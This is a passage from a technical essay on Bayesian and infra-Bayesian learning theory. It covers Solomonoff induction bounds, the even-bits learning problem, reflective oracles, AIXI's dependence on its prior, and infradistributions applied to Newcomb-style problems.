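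Suppose the true sequence is deterministic and a 100-bit program prints it. That program has zero log loss, so the mixture's total loss over the infinite sequence is at most 69 nats plus the constant. The probability a forecast gives to the wrong symbol never exceeds its log loss, so these probabilities also add up to at most 69 plus the constant. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, quote this bound along with Solomonoff's version for random sequences. If a k-bit program computes the true probabilities, the squared differences between the true and forecast probabilities have an expected sum of at most k ln √2 (about 35 for 100 bits) plus a constant.

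These bounds cover a huge range of truths. The square-free sequence, whose probability vanishes under every machine in Matolcsi's finite-state class, has a short program, so the universal mixture soon predicts it. Someone who thinks the laws of nature are computable can argue that the universal prior has a grain of truth about everything, and that non-realizability is a problem only for small hypothesis classes.

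### A regularity inside noise

A hard test for this reply is a sequence in which every even-numbered bit is 0 and the odd-numbered bits follow no computable pattern, not even a probabilistic one. A person would soon learn to expect the 0s. Practical problems can have the same form, as in Bauwens and Kuznetsov's example of a learner that sorts films into colour and black-and-white. The label is easy to work out from the film, but nobody has a realistic model of which films will come next.

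No computable hypothesis describes the whole sequence, so Solomonoff's error bound does not apply. The log-loss bound still applies, but it limits only the total loss. Let H be the hypothesis, with prior weight 1/1000, that the odd bits are fair coin flips and the even bits are certain to be 0. Over two million bits, H has a log loss of 693,147 nats, all of it on the odd bits, and the mixture's total can't exceed this by more than 6.9 nats. But the mixture may do better than H on the odd bits, because other hypotheses may predict some stretches of them better. If its loss on the odd bits is 1% lower than H's, a difference of 6,931 nats, it could assign probability 1/2 to 0 on 10,000 of the even bits and still satisfy the bound.

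If the odd bits come from a fair coin, the chance that the mixture ever saves more than 7 nats on them is below one in a thousand, so its loss on the even bits almost certainly stays under 14 nats forever. The difficulty arises only when no computable distribution generates the odd bits.

A better benchmark than H would copy the mixture's forecasts on the odd bits and give every even bit probability 1 of being 0. Its total log loss would be lower than the mixture's by the mixture's loss on the even bits. If this benchmark were in the hypothesis class with weight w, the mixture's loss on the even bits could not exceed ln(1/w). But no program computes the universal mixture's forecasts exactly, so the benchmark falls outside the class.

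Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane nevertheless proved, in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (2011), that the universal predictor learns the even bits. Suppose a computable rule either predicts the next bit or abstains after each history. If, on a particular sequence, the rule predicts infinitely often and is right every time it predicts, then the universal predictor's probability for the correct bit at those positions converges to 1, whatever the other bits are.

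The proof considers the programs that print the history so far and then break the rule. Because the rule is computable, one can stop each program at the moment it breaks the rule, which turns it into a program that prints a single finite string and halts. Flipping the last bit of a string changes the length of its shortest program by at most a constant, so the programs that break the rule at the next step have about as much weight as those that print exactly the true history and halt. As the history grows, the programs that halt there become a vanishing fraction of all the programs that print it, most of which keep printing. The proof took this last fact from an unpublished result by other researchers, but Bauwens and Kuznetsov have since proved, without relying on it, that the errors shrink to zero.

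The theorem holds for a *normalised* predictor. Some programs print a few bits and then run forever without printing another, so the mixture's probabilities for 0 and 1 add up to less than 1. Normalising rescales them to add up to 1. Lattimore and colleagues constructed a sequence in which each even bit copies the bit before it, and the unnormalised probability of the correct even bit does not converge to 1. The missing probability is for the sequence ending, and the wrong bit's probability still converges to 0. The defect is small and normalising repairs it. In most other results about Solomonoff's predictor, the difference does not matter.

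Bauwens and Kuznetsov also worked out how fast the mixture learns. For a sequence that a k-bit program prints, the errors add up to at most about 0.69k. The errors on the even bits have no such limit, because for infinitely many lengths N, some sequence with 0s in the even positions makes them add up to at least the order of log N/(log log N)². This lower bound grows extremely slowly, and the squared errors do have a finite sum. But for a general pattern with a k-bit program, the upper bound on that sum is proportional to k⁴ × 4^k, and 4^k alone is about a trillion at 20 bits. Bauwens and Kuznetsov do not know whether a much smaller upper bound holds.

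A mixture does much better if each of its hypotheses forecasts only the labels and takes everything else as given. The bound of 0.69 per bit of program, plus a constant, then holds again whatever the inputs are. A Bayesian can therefore use hypotheses that describe only part of the world, provided that someone has decided in advance which part to forecast. An agent's own actions, for example, need no forecast. Its observations are harder to divide into those to forecast and those to take as given, because nobody knows beforehand which of them will be regular.

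All these theorems concern patterns that hold without exception. Suppose instead that the even bits are 0 only 90% of the time, independently of one another and of the odd bits. Lattimore and colleagues left open whether the forecast for the even bits converges to 0.9, and the new results by Bauwens and Kuznetsov cover only deterministic patterns. In *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, Matolcsi conjectures that the forecast does converge, but still counts the difficulty of these proofs in favour of infra-Bayesianism, because learning that every second bit is 0 "shouldn't be a hard theorem". A single hypothesis that fixes the even bits and puts no constraint on the odd ones is much closer to what a person learns.

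### When every mixture falls short

The log-loss bound depends on each hypothesis having a positive weight. At most countably many hypotheses can have one, and many natural classes are uncountable, such as the class of sequences with 0s in the even positions. Ryabko proved two results about classes of any size, one for the realizable case and one for the non-realizable case.

In the realizable case, some distribution in the class generates the data. Ryabko proved that, for any class and any forecasting method, some mixture of countably many members of the class does nearly as well as that method. Whichever member is true, the mixture's expected total log loss over n observations exceeds the method's by at most 8 log₂ n bits, plus smaller terms. Over a million observations, the main term is about 160 bits, or 0.00016 bits per observation. The bound holds even when the data are too unpredictable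 for any method's average loss to reach zero.

One of Ryabko's examples is the class of all deterministic sequences in which the long-run share of 1s is one third. Each member forecasts with certainty. The best guarantee for the whole class comes from forecasting a 1 with probability ⅓ every time, which gives a loss of about 0.92 bits per symbol. A suitable mixture of countably many of the sequences has the same average loss.

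In the non-realizable case, the data can be any sequence, and the aim is to predict nearly as well as the best member of the class. Ryabko constructed a class for which some method achieves this but every mixture fails. For each sequence x of 0s and 1s in which a quarter of the symbols are 1s, the class contains one expert. As long as the data match x, the expert forecasts a 1 with probability ¼. After the first mismatch, it always forecasts the symbol 2 with certainty.

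When the data are x, the expert for x loses about 0.81 bits per symbol, and so does a simple method that ignores the experts and always forecasts a 1 with probability ¼. A mixture of the experts loses more because it also has to identify the right expert. After n symbols, only the experts whose sequences have matched the data so far are still useful. There are so many possible sequences that the combined prior weight of these experts typically shrinks by a further 0.81 bits per symbol. For any prior over the experts, the mixture therefore loses at least 1.62 bits per symbol on some of these sequences, which is more than the 1.58 lost by guessing evenly among the three symbols.

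This class has to be uncountable, because the log-loss bound rules out such a failure for any countable class. Solomonoff's mixture therefore still competes with every computable hypothesis. But the example shows that a mixture of useful hypotheses is not always useful, however many it includes.

Ryabko advises making the class large enough to include the truth by treating whatever one doesn't understand as an arbitrary sequence. For the even bits, that class contains all sequences with 0s in the even positions. Averaging uniformly over it gives H, which makes no errors on the even bits. So a Bayesian who knows where the regularity is has an excellent prior for this problem. But a learner that must discover the regularity needs a mixture of many such priors, and the log-loss bound again covers only the total loss.

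### A predictor that its own prior leaves out

The universal mixture contains every computable hypothesis, but its forecasts are not computable. Suppose a source always produces the bit to which the normalised universal predictor assigns the lower probability. No program can simulate this source, and the predictor always gives the true bit a probability of at most ½. The log-loss bound still holds, because the mixture contains the fair-coin hypothesis and the predictor's total loss stays within a constant of that hypothesis's loss. The forecasts therefore approach ½, but someone who bets at even odds on the bit with the higher forecast probability loses every bet.

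The source is artificial, but the same gap appears whenever universal predictors share a world, because each is too complex to be one of the others' hypotheses. A *reflective oracle*, an idea published by Benja Fallenstein and colleagues in 2015, removes this obstacle for idealised agents. It answers questions of the form "does this program, given this input, produce this output with a probability above p?", even about programs that consult the oracle themselves. It answers yes if the true probability is above p and no if it is below p, and may answer at random if it is exactly p.

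The oracle's random answers defeat the two-lever machine argument against self-prediction. If a player asks the oracle whether the player is more likely than not to pull the left lever, and then does the opposite of what the answer predicts, any fixed answer is false. But if the oracle answers yes with probability ½, the player pulls left with probability exactly ½, which is the only case where the oracle may answer at random.

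Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Fallenstein applied the idea to Bayesian agents in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016). Their class contains every environment computable with a given reflective oracle. An agent that acts optimally for a mixture over this class is computable with the same oracle. The class therefore includes environments that contain other such agents, and each agent has a grain of truth about the rest. In the matching-pennies game, for example, each player can consider the hypothesis that the other is also a Bayesian who learns from the history of play.

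Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), including Leike and Taylor, extended and corrected this work in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. The 2016 paper had proved convergence for agents that use *Thompson sampling*, which means acting for a while on one hypothesis drawn at random from the posterior. It had not fully solved Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, which concerns players who maximise expected reward under their whole posterior. The new paper proves that such players end up close to a Nash equilibrium when they repeatedly play a known game. When the players don't know the game, the proof still relies on Thompson sampling.

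Two further papers concern agents that are part of the world they predict. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans et al., 2025) uses a version of the oracle to define a mixture over whole universes, including universes that contain agents who use the same mixture. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) examines a simpler approach, in which a universal predictor treats the agent's actions and observations as one long sequence. This approach may lose the guarantees of a mixture over environments, according to the summary in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026). The difficulty resembles the one with the even bits, with the agent's own actions in place of the odd bits.

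Reflective oracles solve the problem of self-reference, but not the problem that an agent is smaller than its world. All the agents must share one oracle, and no program can compute its answers exactly. For some oracles, an algorithm can produce estimates that converge to the right answers, but nobody can tell how close the estimates are at any given time. An agent that runs on ordinary hardware still can't hold an exact model of a world that contains it, which was Kosoy and Appel's original objection.

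### Acting on a universal prior

The log-loss bound compares forecasts of a single sequence. An agent's actions help determine which sequence it sees, so two policies generally produce different sequences. A bound on the forecasts along one sequence therefore does not limit how much the agent loses by not following a policy that leads to another.

Hutter's *AIXI*, the standard model of an agent with a universal prior, chooses the policy with the highest expected reward under a universal mixture of environments. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), it is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward under that prior, although others may do better in particular environments. The value of this guarantee depends on the prior, which varies with the universal programming language used to define it. Switching languages changes the weights by at most constant factors, which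 adds only a constant to the total log loss in prediction.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the choice of universal prior can be disastrous for an agent that acts. They construct a *dogmatic prior* for any computable policy, such as always pulling the right lever. Suppose an environment ν behaves exactly like an ordinary universal mixture ξ while the agent follows the policy, and gives no reward ever again once the agent deviates. A new mixture puts weight ½ on ν and 0.005 on ξ. This mixture is also universal, because it gives positive weight to every environment that ξ does.

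Suppose the right lever really pays 5 cents a pull on average and the left lever 80 cents. While the agent pulls right, ν and ξ make identical forecasts, so no observation can change their relative weights. The agent remains 99% sure that pulling left even once would end all reward, so it values the left lever at just under one cent a pull at most. As long as it expects more than a cent a pull from the right lever, it never tries the left one and gives up an average of 75 cents a pull.

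The same change of prior barely worsens the forecasts. The new mixture assigns every history at least 0.005 times the probability that ξ does, so its total log loss exceeds that of ξ by at most ln 200 ≈ 5.3 nats. The agent learns exactly how often the right lever pays. Its belief about the left lever is false, but it never observes anything that would count against that belief.

The construction amounts to a trap that exists only in the agent's beliefs. It is extreme, and Leike and Hutter call the programming languages behind it unnatural. Nobody has shown that a language people would choose produces anything like it, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural programming language either. One proposal was to run a random process in which universal machines simulate one another and see which machines it visits most often in the long run, but the process has no stable long-run distribution.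 Another is to require short translations to and from some reference language, which leaves open how to choose the reference. The result shows that an agent can give every computable environment a positive weight and still never learn to act well, but it does not show that AIXI would behave badly under a reasonable prior.

Some acting agents avoid the problem. An agent that cares only about its next reward succeeds at predicting sequences under any universal prior, because no threat about the distant future can deter it. A Bayesian agent with a long enough horizon also learns to act optimally if its class contains only worlds with a limited number of visible states and no way to get stuck. Other agents can explore more than their prior recommends. Tor Lattimore designed one that does this, and its average shortfall from the best achievable reward goes to zero in every computable environment,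 whatever the universal prior. But it must sometimes take actions that it believes are probably very harmful or dangerous. The shortfall is also measured only against what the agent can still achieve from its present situation, so an agent that has walked into a trap can meet this standard.

Ebtekar and Cohen propose a safer approach in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026). Their universal Bayesian agent explores only by letting a mentor act in its place, and it also hands over control when its estimate of future reward triggers an override. The expected number of exploratory mentor steps in the first T steps is on the order of T^(2/3) log T, so their share shrinks to zero as T grows. The safety guarantee depends on the weight the agent's prior gives to the true environment, so it is a guarantee for the realizable case.

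Real systems can only approximate a universal mixture, and Suwandi shows how acting makes the approximation errors worse. Suppose the true environment has a prior weight of 1/1000. With an exact mixture, the expected sum of the forecasts' squared errors is at most 6.9. For a learned model whose total log loss in training, averaged over environments drawn from the prior, is 0.01 bits higher than the mixture's, the bound rises to about 28, because the model's errors may be concentrated in rare environments like this one. If the agent's policy also reaches some situations 100 times as often as the training policy did, the bound rises to about 840. Suwandi proves that infinitely many computable environments can have errors of this order. An agent that plans with such a model is also likely to run into the errors, since it looks for the actions with the best predicted outcomes.

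For prediction, the Bayesian reply is largely right. A mixture predicts almost as well as each of its hypotheses on any data, and with unlimited computing power it also learns exact regularities in a world that it otherwise can't describe. The example of a sequence in which only the even bits are predictable is therefore a weak argument for infra-Bayesianism on its own. An agent that uses a mixture to choose actions is guaranteed the highest expected reward under its own prior, but this guarantee is of little use if the prior is bad or omits the truth. Kosoy and Appel's case is stronger for agents that act and for learners without the computing power to run a universal mixture.

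## Hypotheses as sets of distributions: infra-Bayesianism, 2017 to 2020

*Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) formalized partial knowledge by defining an *incomplete model* as a convex set of probability distributions over infinite sequences of observations. For example, someone who knows only that every even-numbered bit of a sequence is 0 can use the set of all distributions under which those bits are certain to be 0. The odd-numbered bits can then come from a fair coin, the digits of π or a process that no computer can predict. Anyone who adopts this model believes that the true distribution is somewhere in the set, and has no view about where.

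An incomplete model can also constrain probabilities without fixing any observation. Suppose a sensor reports 0, 1 or 2, and each report has a 30% chance of being random, with the three values equally likely. Each value then has a probability of at least 0.1 in every report, whatever the sensor is measuring. The set of all distributions with this property describes the sensor's noise without constraining anything else.

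### Forecasts that converge to a set

Kosoy's main theorem is that, for any countable list of incomplete models, some forecasting method learns every true model on the list. A model M is true if it contains the true distribution. Conditioning the members of M on the first n observations gives a new set, Mₙ. If M is true, then with probability 1 the distance from the forecast to Mₙ shrinks to zero as n grows.

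The true distribution can be any member of M, and the source may react to the forecasts. An adversary could set each odd bit to whichever value the forecaster thinks less likely. The forecaster's probability that the next even bit is 0 would still converge to 1.

The theorem also covers the noisy pattern that Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane left open for Solomonoff's predictor. Let M contain every distribution in which each even bit is 0 with probability 0.9, given everything before it. If M is on the list and contains the true distribution, the probability Kosoy's forecaster gives to the next even bit being 0 converges to 0.9, whatever produces the odd bits. This doesn't settle the question for Solomonoff's predictor. The list can include every pattern of this kind that a computer program can specify, since there are only countably many programs.

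The convergence is weaker than in the Blackwell–Dubins theorem. Total variation distance takes account of every event, including events that depend on the whole infinite future. Kosoy uses the *Kantorovich–Rubinstein metric*:

d(P, Q) = the largest value of E_P[f] − E_Q[f] over all functions f with ‖f‖ ≤ 1.

Here ‖f‖ is the largest absolute value of f plus the fastest rate at which f changes from one sequence to another. In Kosoy's example, two sequences are 2^−k apart if they first differ k steps into the future. A function with ‖f‖ ≤ 1 can therefore depend only very slightly on the distant future.

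Suppose that after n bits a forecaster is sure that the even bits will be 0 for the next n bits and that an even bit will be 1 soon afterwards. Under every distribution in M the even bits are 0 forever, so the forecast's total variation distance to M is 1, the maximum, for every n. Its Kantorovich–Rubinstein distance to M is at most 2^−n, which goes to zero as n grows. The theorem thus guarantees good forecasts for any fixed number of steps ahead, but not for the entire future at once.

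The proof treats forecast probabilities as prices in a betting market, where a contract that pays $1 if an event happens costs the event's forecast probability in dollars. For each model M, Kosoy introduces gamblers who bet only when the prices are inconsistent with M. Because M is convex, any forecast clearly outside it allows a bet with a positive expected gain under every distribution in M. For example, if the next even bit is certain to be 0 under M but the forecast gives this only a 70% chance, a gambler can pay 70 cents for a contract that is certain to pay $1 under M.

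If gaps like this kept appearing, the gambler would make an unlimited profit. Kosoy uses a fixed-point theorem to show that there are always prices at which the gamblers as a group make no net profit, whatever happens next. Each gambler can lose only a limited amount, so none can win an unlimited amount from the rest, and the gaps must shrink to zero. Kosoy adapted this construction from logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or refuted.

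The theorem concerns a forecaster who observes but never has to act, and it gives no rate of convergence. Kosoy also sets aside how much computing power the forecaster would need.

### Laws and their value

In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), Appel and Kosoy, writing as Diffractor and Vanessa, took up the problem of acting. The obvious way to extend an incomplete model to acting is to use a set of environments, but different sets can represent the same hypothesis. Suppose an agent pulls one of two levers and a lamp lights up red or green. In environment A the lamp is always red, and in environment B it is always green. In environment C it is red if the agent pulls left and green if the agent pulls right. Adding C to the set {A, B} doesn't change the hypothesis, because an agent that pulls left sees what it would see in A, and one that pulls right sees what it would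 see in B.

Appel and Kosoy therefore define a hypothesis as a *law* Λ, which assigns to each policy π a credal set Λ(π) of distributions over histories. Any set of environments generates a law. Each environment produces one distribution under π, and Λ(π) is the closed convex hull of these distributions. An ordinary environment is the special case in which every credal set has exactly one member.

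The term "law" comes from later work. Appel and Kosoy used the term "belief functions", and their notation is now obsolete. The current notation is in Brittany Gelb's series *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, which began in 2025 and includes the tutorial on reinforcement learning. Gelb works with losses, so the worst case is a maximum, rather than the minimum it would be with rewards.

An infra-Bayesian agent has a prior ζ over laws. If U is the total reward, the value of a policy is

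V(π) = Σ ζ(Λ) × min over P in Λ(π) of E_P[U],

where the sum runs over all the laws in the hypothesis class. The agent averages across laws as a Bayesian would and assumes the worst within each one.

The right lever of the two-lever machine pays $1 half the time. Suppose the player gives equal weight to two laws about the left lever. Under the "good" law, each pull pays $1 with a probability between 0.6 and 0.8, which can vary in any way from pull to pull. Under the "poor" law, the range is 0.2 to 0.4. For a single pull, the left lever is worth ½ × 0.6 + ½ × 0.2 = $0.40 in the worst case and the right lever is worth $0.50, so the player pulls right.

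Because the agent averages over laws, it is less pessimistic than an agent that applies maximin to everything it considers possible. For example, the player might also give some weight to a law that puts no constraint on either lever. In the worst case under that law, neither lever ever pays, whatever the player does. The law therefore adds zero to the value of every policy and can't affect the choice between them. The same is true of any law under which all policies have the same lower expectation, except that the amount it adds may not be zero.

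A prior over laws can equivalently be described by a single credal set for each policy π. This set contains every average formed by choosing one distribution from each law's set and weighting the choices by the prior. Its lower expectation is V(π). A prior over laws is therefore itself a law, just as a Bayesian mixture of environments is itself an environment.

### Learning which laws hold

Regret works much as it does for ordinary environments. The benchmark is now the best lower expectation that any policy achieves under the law, and the regret of π against Λ is the gap between this benchmark and the lower expectation of π:

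Reg(π, Λ) = max over π′ of min over P in Λ(π′) of E_P[U] − min over P in Λ(π) of E_P[U].

If the player in the example has 1,000 pulls, the best guarantee is $600 under the good law, from always pulling left, and $500 under the poor law, from always pulling right. Suppose the player pulls left 100 times, stays with left if more than 50 of those pulls pay, and otherwise switches to right for good. Under the good law, the chance of wrongly switching is at most 2.7%, and the regret is at most about $2.50. Under the poor law, the test costs up to $30 and the chance of wrongly staying is at most 1.7%, so the regret is below $35. With more pulls, the player can run a longer test, and the regret per pull goes to zero.

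A class of laws is *learnable* if there are policies, one for each discount factor γ, whose regret against every law in the class goes to zero as γ approaches 1. (Total reward is scaled to between 0 and 1.) Gelb's *Proof Section to an Introduction to Credal Sets and Infra-Bayes Learnability* proves that if a countable class is learnable and the prior gives every law in it a positive weight, the policies with the highest value V also learn the class.

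Suppose some policies learn the class. A finite number of laws carry nearly all the prior weight, and for γ close enough to 1 these policies have very little regret against any of those laws. The remaining laws add little to the prior-weighted average of the regrets, so this average goes to zero. The policies that maximise V also minimise this average, so their average goes to zero as well. Their regret against each law of positive weight must then go to zero, because if their regret against a law of weight w stayed above some r > 0, the average would stay above w × r.

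Not every class is learnable. Every environment is a law, so an infra-Bayesian player fails just as a Bayesian one does on the jammed-lever machine, where the player can't tell which lever is the trap. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* treats traps as a separate open problem, outside the scope of the theory.

For a learnable class, the agent's guarantee extends to environments that it could never represent. Suppose the true environment is one of those that generate some law Λ in the class. The distribution that actually governs the agent's history then belongs to Λ(π), so

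true expected reward ≥ lower expectation under Λ ≥ best guarantee under Λ − regret.

As γ approaches 1, the agent earns at least what the best policy for Λ guarantees, up to a vanishing amount. The agent needs only a law that is true of the environment, not an exact description of it, which may be uncomputable. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy contrasted this with Bayesianism in terms of complexity. A Bayesian agent can use only hypotheses it has the resources to compute, so it is certain from the start that the whole world is simple enough for it to compute. An infra-Bayesian agent needs only some properties of the world to be simple.

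This rules out the planted fault in Matolcsi's bandit learner, which plays a costly action Y for as long as the observations alternate. Under the law that leaves the observations completely unconstrained, the best guarantee is a total cost of zero, achieved by never playing Y, because the cost depends only on the agent's own actions. A policy's regret is then the most that playing Y can cost it over all possible sequences of observations. A policy with low regret against this law therefore incurs little cost from Y on every sequence, including any that nobody anticipated.

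The same law doesn't necessarily stop the agent in the Morse code example from obeying false messages, because there the observations themselves carry loss. The worst case is observing a 1, which carries loss, in every round. A policy that obeys the messages can do better than that because they contain many 0s.

The guarantee is also only as good as the true laws in the class. On the earlier machine, the left lever pays only straight after a pull of the right one. A law that fixes the right lever's odds at one half and places no constraint on the left lever is true of this machine, and it guarantees $0.50 a pull. Alternating between the levers would earn $0.75, but to be sure of learning this, the player needs a law that connects the left lever's payouts to the previous pull. So the theory replaces the assumption that the class contains the truth with the much weaker assumption that it contains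 something both true and useful.

### A bet against a predictor

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* illustrates the difference between the two kinds of agent with a bet. Omega, a very good predictor, asks one of two unrelated yes-or-no questions, each with an even chance that the answer is yes. The bettor can reply yes or no, or decline to bet. A correct reply wins $1.10 and a wrong one costs $1. Omega knows both answers and can predict the bettor's replies, so whenever the bettor would get one of the questions wrong, Omega asks that one.

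A Bayesian bettor has a single joint distribution over the two answers and Omega's choice. If it also makes the usual assumption that its reply doesn't affect the true answer, then whichever question Omega asks, it gives at least one of the two replies a chance of ½ or more of being right. Betting therefore seems to be worth at least 0.5 × 1.10 − 0.5 × 1 = $0.05, so the bettor always accepts. But it has only a one-in-four chance of being right about both questions, and otherwise Omega asks one it gets wrong. The true expected result is 0.25 × 1.10 − 0.75 × 1 = −$0.475 a round. Further rounds don't help, because the same calculation favours betting under any distribution that respects the assumption.

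A maximin agent can use a credal set in which the answers are fair and independent, and Omega's choice may depend on them in any way. The agent evaluates a plan, such as replying yes to either question, by its expected utility under the worst distribution in the set.

| True answers | Probability | Omega asks | Result of replying yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes | ¼ | either question | +$1.10 |
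| yes, no | ¼ | the second question | −$1 |
| no, yes | ¼ | the first question | −$1 |
| no, no | ¼ | either question | −$1 |

The lower expectation is again −$0.475, as it is for any other pair of replies. Betting on one question and declining the other is slightly worse, at −$0.50, because Omega can choose to ask the question the agent bets on only when the agent would get it wrong. Declining both is worth zero, so the agent declines both.

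The example depends heavily on the assumption that replies don't affect the answers. A Bayesian could also consider hypotheses in which whatever it replies tends to turn out wrong. These hypotheses are wrong about cause and effect, but they predict the payouts correctly, and a Bayesian who included them would soon learn to decline. With a credal set, the agent can decline from the first round without needing such hypotheses.

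The result would also change if the agent could decide each reply by a coin toss that Omega couldn't foresee. It would then be right half the time whichever question Omega asked, and betting really would be worth $0.05. Appel and Kosoy avoid relying on such a coin by considering only *deterministic* policies, which never choose at random. To randomise, an agent has to use a random number generator in the environment, and a law can leave open whether that generator is biased or whether someone else can predict it. If the agent's law allows Omega to foresee the toss, the agent still declines to bet.

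### Updating without abandoning the plan

So far the agent chooses a whole policy at the start and follows it. To reconsider along the way, it needs a way to update its beliefs. The simplest method for a credal set is to update each distribution separately by Bayes' rule. Appel and Kosoy show with a small example that this can make the agent disagree with its own plan.

An agent sees the result of a fair coin flip and says "heads" or "tails". In an environment called COPY, the agent gets a reward of 1 if it says what the coin shows and 0 if it doesn't. In REVERSE HEADS, it gets 0.5 after tails whatever it says, but after heads it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent has Knightian uncertainty about which environment it is in. When the coin shows tails, saying "tails" is best in COPY and doesn't affect the reward in REVERSE HEADS, so the agent only has to decide what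 to say after heads.

| Policy | Expected reward in COPY | Expected reward in REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Say what the coin shows | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Maximin recommends always saying "tails". Suppose the coin lands heads. Both environments gave this a probability of ½, so updating each one separately keeps both in the set and favors neither. Saying "heads" now gives 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" gives 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. The worst case is 0 for both replies, so the agent no longer has any reason to keep to its plan.

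A small change to the rewards makes the agent prefer to break its plan. Suppose saying "heads" after heads pays 0.1 in REVERSE HEADS instead of 0. The worst case for saying what the coin shows rises only to 0.3, so always saying "tails" is still the better plan. But after the coin lands heads, the worst case is 0.1 for saying "heads" and 0 for saying "tails", so the agent says "heads". Its guarantee, measured from the start, drops from 0.5 to 0.3.

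The plan was good because it balanced the two branches. Saying "tails" after heads helps the agent in REVERSE HEADS, where it can't do well after tails, and hurts it in COPY, where it can. An agent that ignores the tails branch once the coin lands heads loses its reason to follow the plan.

Appel and Kosoy fix this by attaching two numbers to each distribution in the set. The *scale* is the probability of the agent's observations under that distribution. The *constant* is the contribution to expected reward from the branches that didn't happen, under the agent's plan for them. In the original example, both environments have a scale of 0.5 after heads. Given that the agent would have said "tails" after tails, the constant is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 in COPY and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. The agent ranks its replies by the smallest value of scale × expected reward + constant across the set.

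| Reply after heads | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tails" | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.5 |
| "Heads" | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 | 0.25 |

These are the same numbers as in the original plan, so the agent keeps to it. The right reply after heads also depends on what the agent would have done after tails. If it had committed itself to saying "heads" after tails, the constants would be 0 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. After heads, saying "tails" would then have a worst case of 0 and saying "heads" a worst case of 0.25, so "heads" would be the better reply. An agent bound by that commitment would have preferred the same reply from the start.

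The scale had no effect in this example because both environments gave heads the same probability. Suppose instead that a distribution P gives an observation a probability of 0.5, and a distribution Q gives it 0.01. If the observation doesn't occur, the agent gets a reward of 0.5. If it does, action a pays 1 under P and 0 under Q, and action b pays 0 under P and 1 under Q. At the start, planning to take a is worth 0.75 under P and 0.495 under Q, and planning to take b is worth 0.25 under P and 0.505 under Q. So a has the better worst case, 0.495 compared with 0.25. If the agent saw the observation and updated P and Q separately, it would rate the two actions equally, since each has a worst case of 0, and would ignore that P made the observation 50 times as likely as Q did. If it instead keeps scales of 0.5 and 0.01 and constants of 0.25 and 0.495 for P and Q respectively, it still prefers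 a.

An *infradistribution* is a generalized credal set whose members carry a scale and a constant. If each member consists of a distribution P, a scale λ and a constant b, the value of a reward function f is

min over the members (λ, P, b) of λ × E_P[f] + b.

An ordinary credal set is the case where every scale is 1 and every constant is 0. After an update, the agent can shift and rescale all the members together so that a guaranteed reward of 0 is again worth 0 and a guaranteed reward of 1 is again worth 1. This doesn't change which action is best, just as dividing by the total probability in Bayes' rule doesn't change the odds. The full theory also allows measures with negative parts if the constant is large enough to compensate, but such measures only appear in intermediate steps of the proofs.

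To stay consistent, an infra-Bayesian agent can't fully separate what it believes from what it is trying to achieve. A Bayesian posterior depends only on the prior and the evidence, so an agent can calculate it before deciding what it wants. The constants in an infra-Bayesian update depend on the reward function and on the agent's plans for situations that never arose.

Kosoy prefers an equivalent description, in which an infradistribution is a rule that gives each reward function a value. For a probability distribution, this rule is linear, so the value of a half-and-half mixture of two bets is the average of their values. For an infradistribution, the rule must be *monotone*, meaning that a reward function that is never lower than another never gets a lower value, and *concave*, meaning that a mixture's value is at least the average. Concavity is the preference for hedging that Gilboa and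 Schmeidler took as an axiom, and it is why, with Ellsberg's unknown urn, tossing a coin to choose the colour was better than naming one.

### Environments that react to the policy

Kosoy sees the problem of dealing with predictors as a special case of non-realizability, because an agent usually can't model something that predicts it. The standard example is *Newcomb's problem*. Omega presents two boxes, a transparent one that contains $1,000 and an opaque one. The agent can take either the opaque box alone or both boxes. Omega has put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

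An environment responds to the agent's past actions, but Omega responds to the agent's policy before the agent has acted. Appel and Kosoy represent this with a set of ordinary environments, one for each policy that Omega might predict. Each environment behaves as though Omega had predicted correctly. If the agent ever departs from the predicted policy, it goes to "Nirvana", a state of infinite reward.

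Suppose the agent takes only the opaque box. It gets $1 million in the environment where Omega predicted this, and reaches Nirvana in the environment where Omega predicted that it would take both, so the worst case is $1 million. If the agent takes both boxes, the worst case is the environment with the correct prediction, where it gets $1,000. Maximin therefore recommends taking only the opaque box. Nirvana's only function is to ensure that a wrong prediction is never the worst case, so that the agent plans as if Omega is always right.

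Infinite rewards look ad hoc, and later work found a more natural form. In *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, a later part of Gelb's series, an action that Omega failed to predict leads to a logical contradiction. Gelb lets the outcome probabilities add up to less than 1, and the missing probability is the probability of a contradiction. Taking only the opaque box has a loss of 0, and taking both has a loss of 1. Missing probability adds no loss, so the worst case is again the one where Omega predicts correctly, and that case determines the value. To have low regret, an agent that has this law in its hypothesis class and plays the game repeatedly must end up taking only the opaque box.

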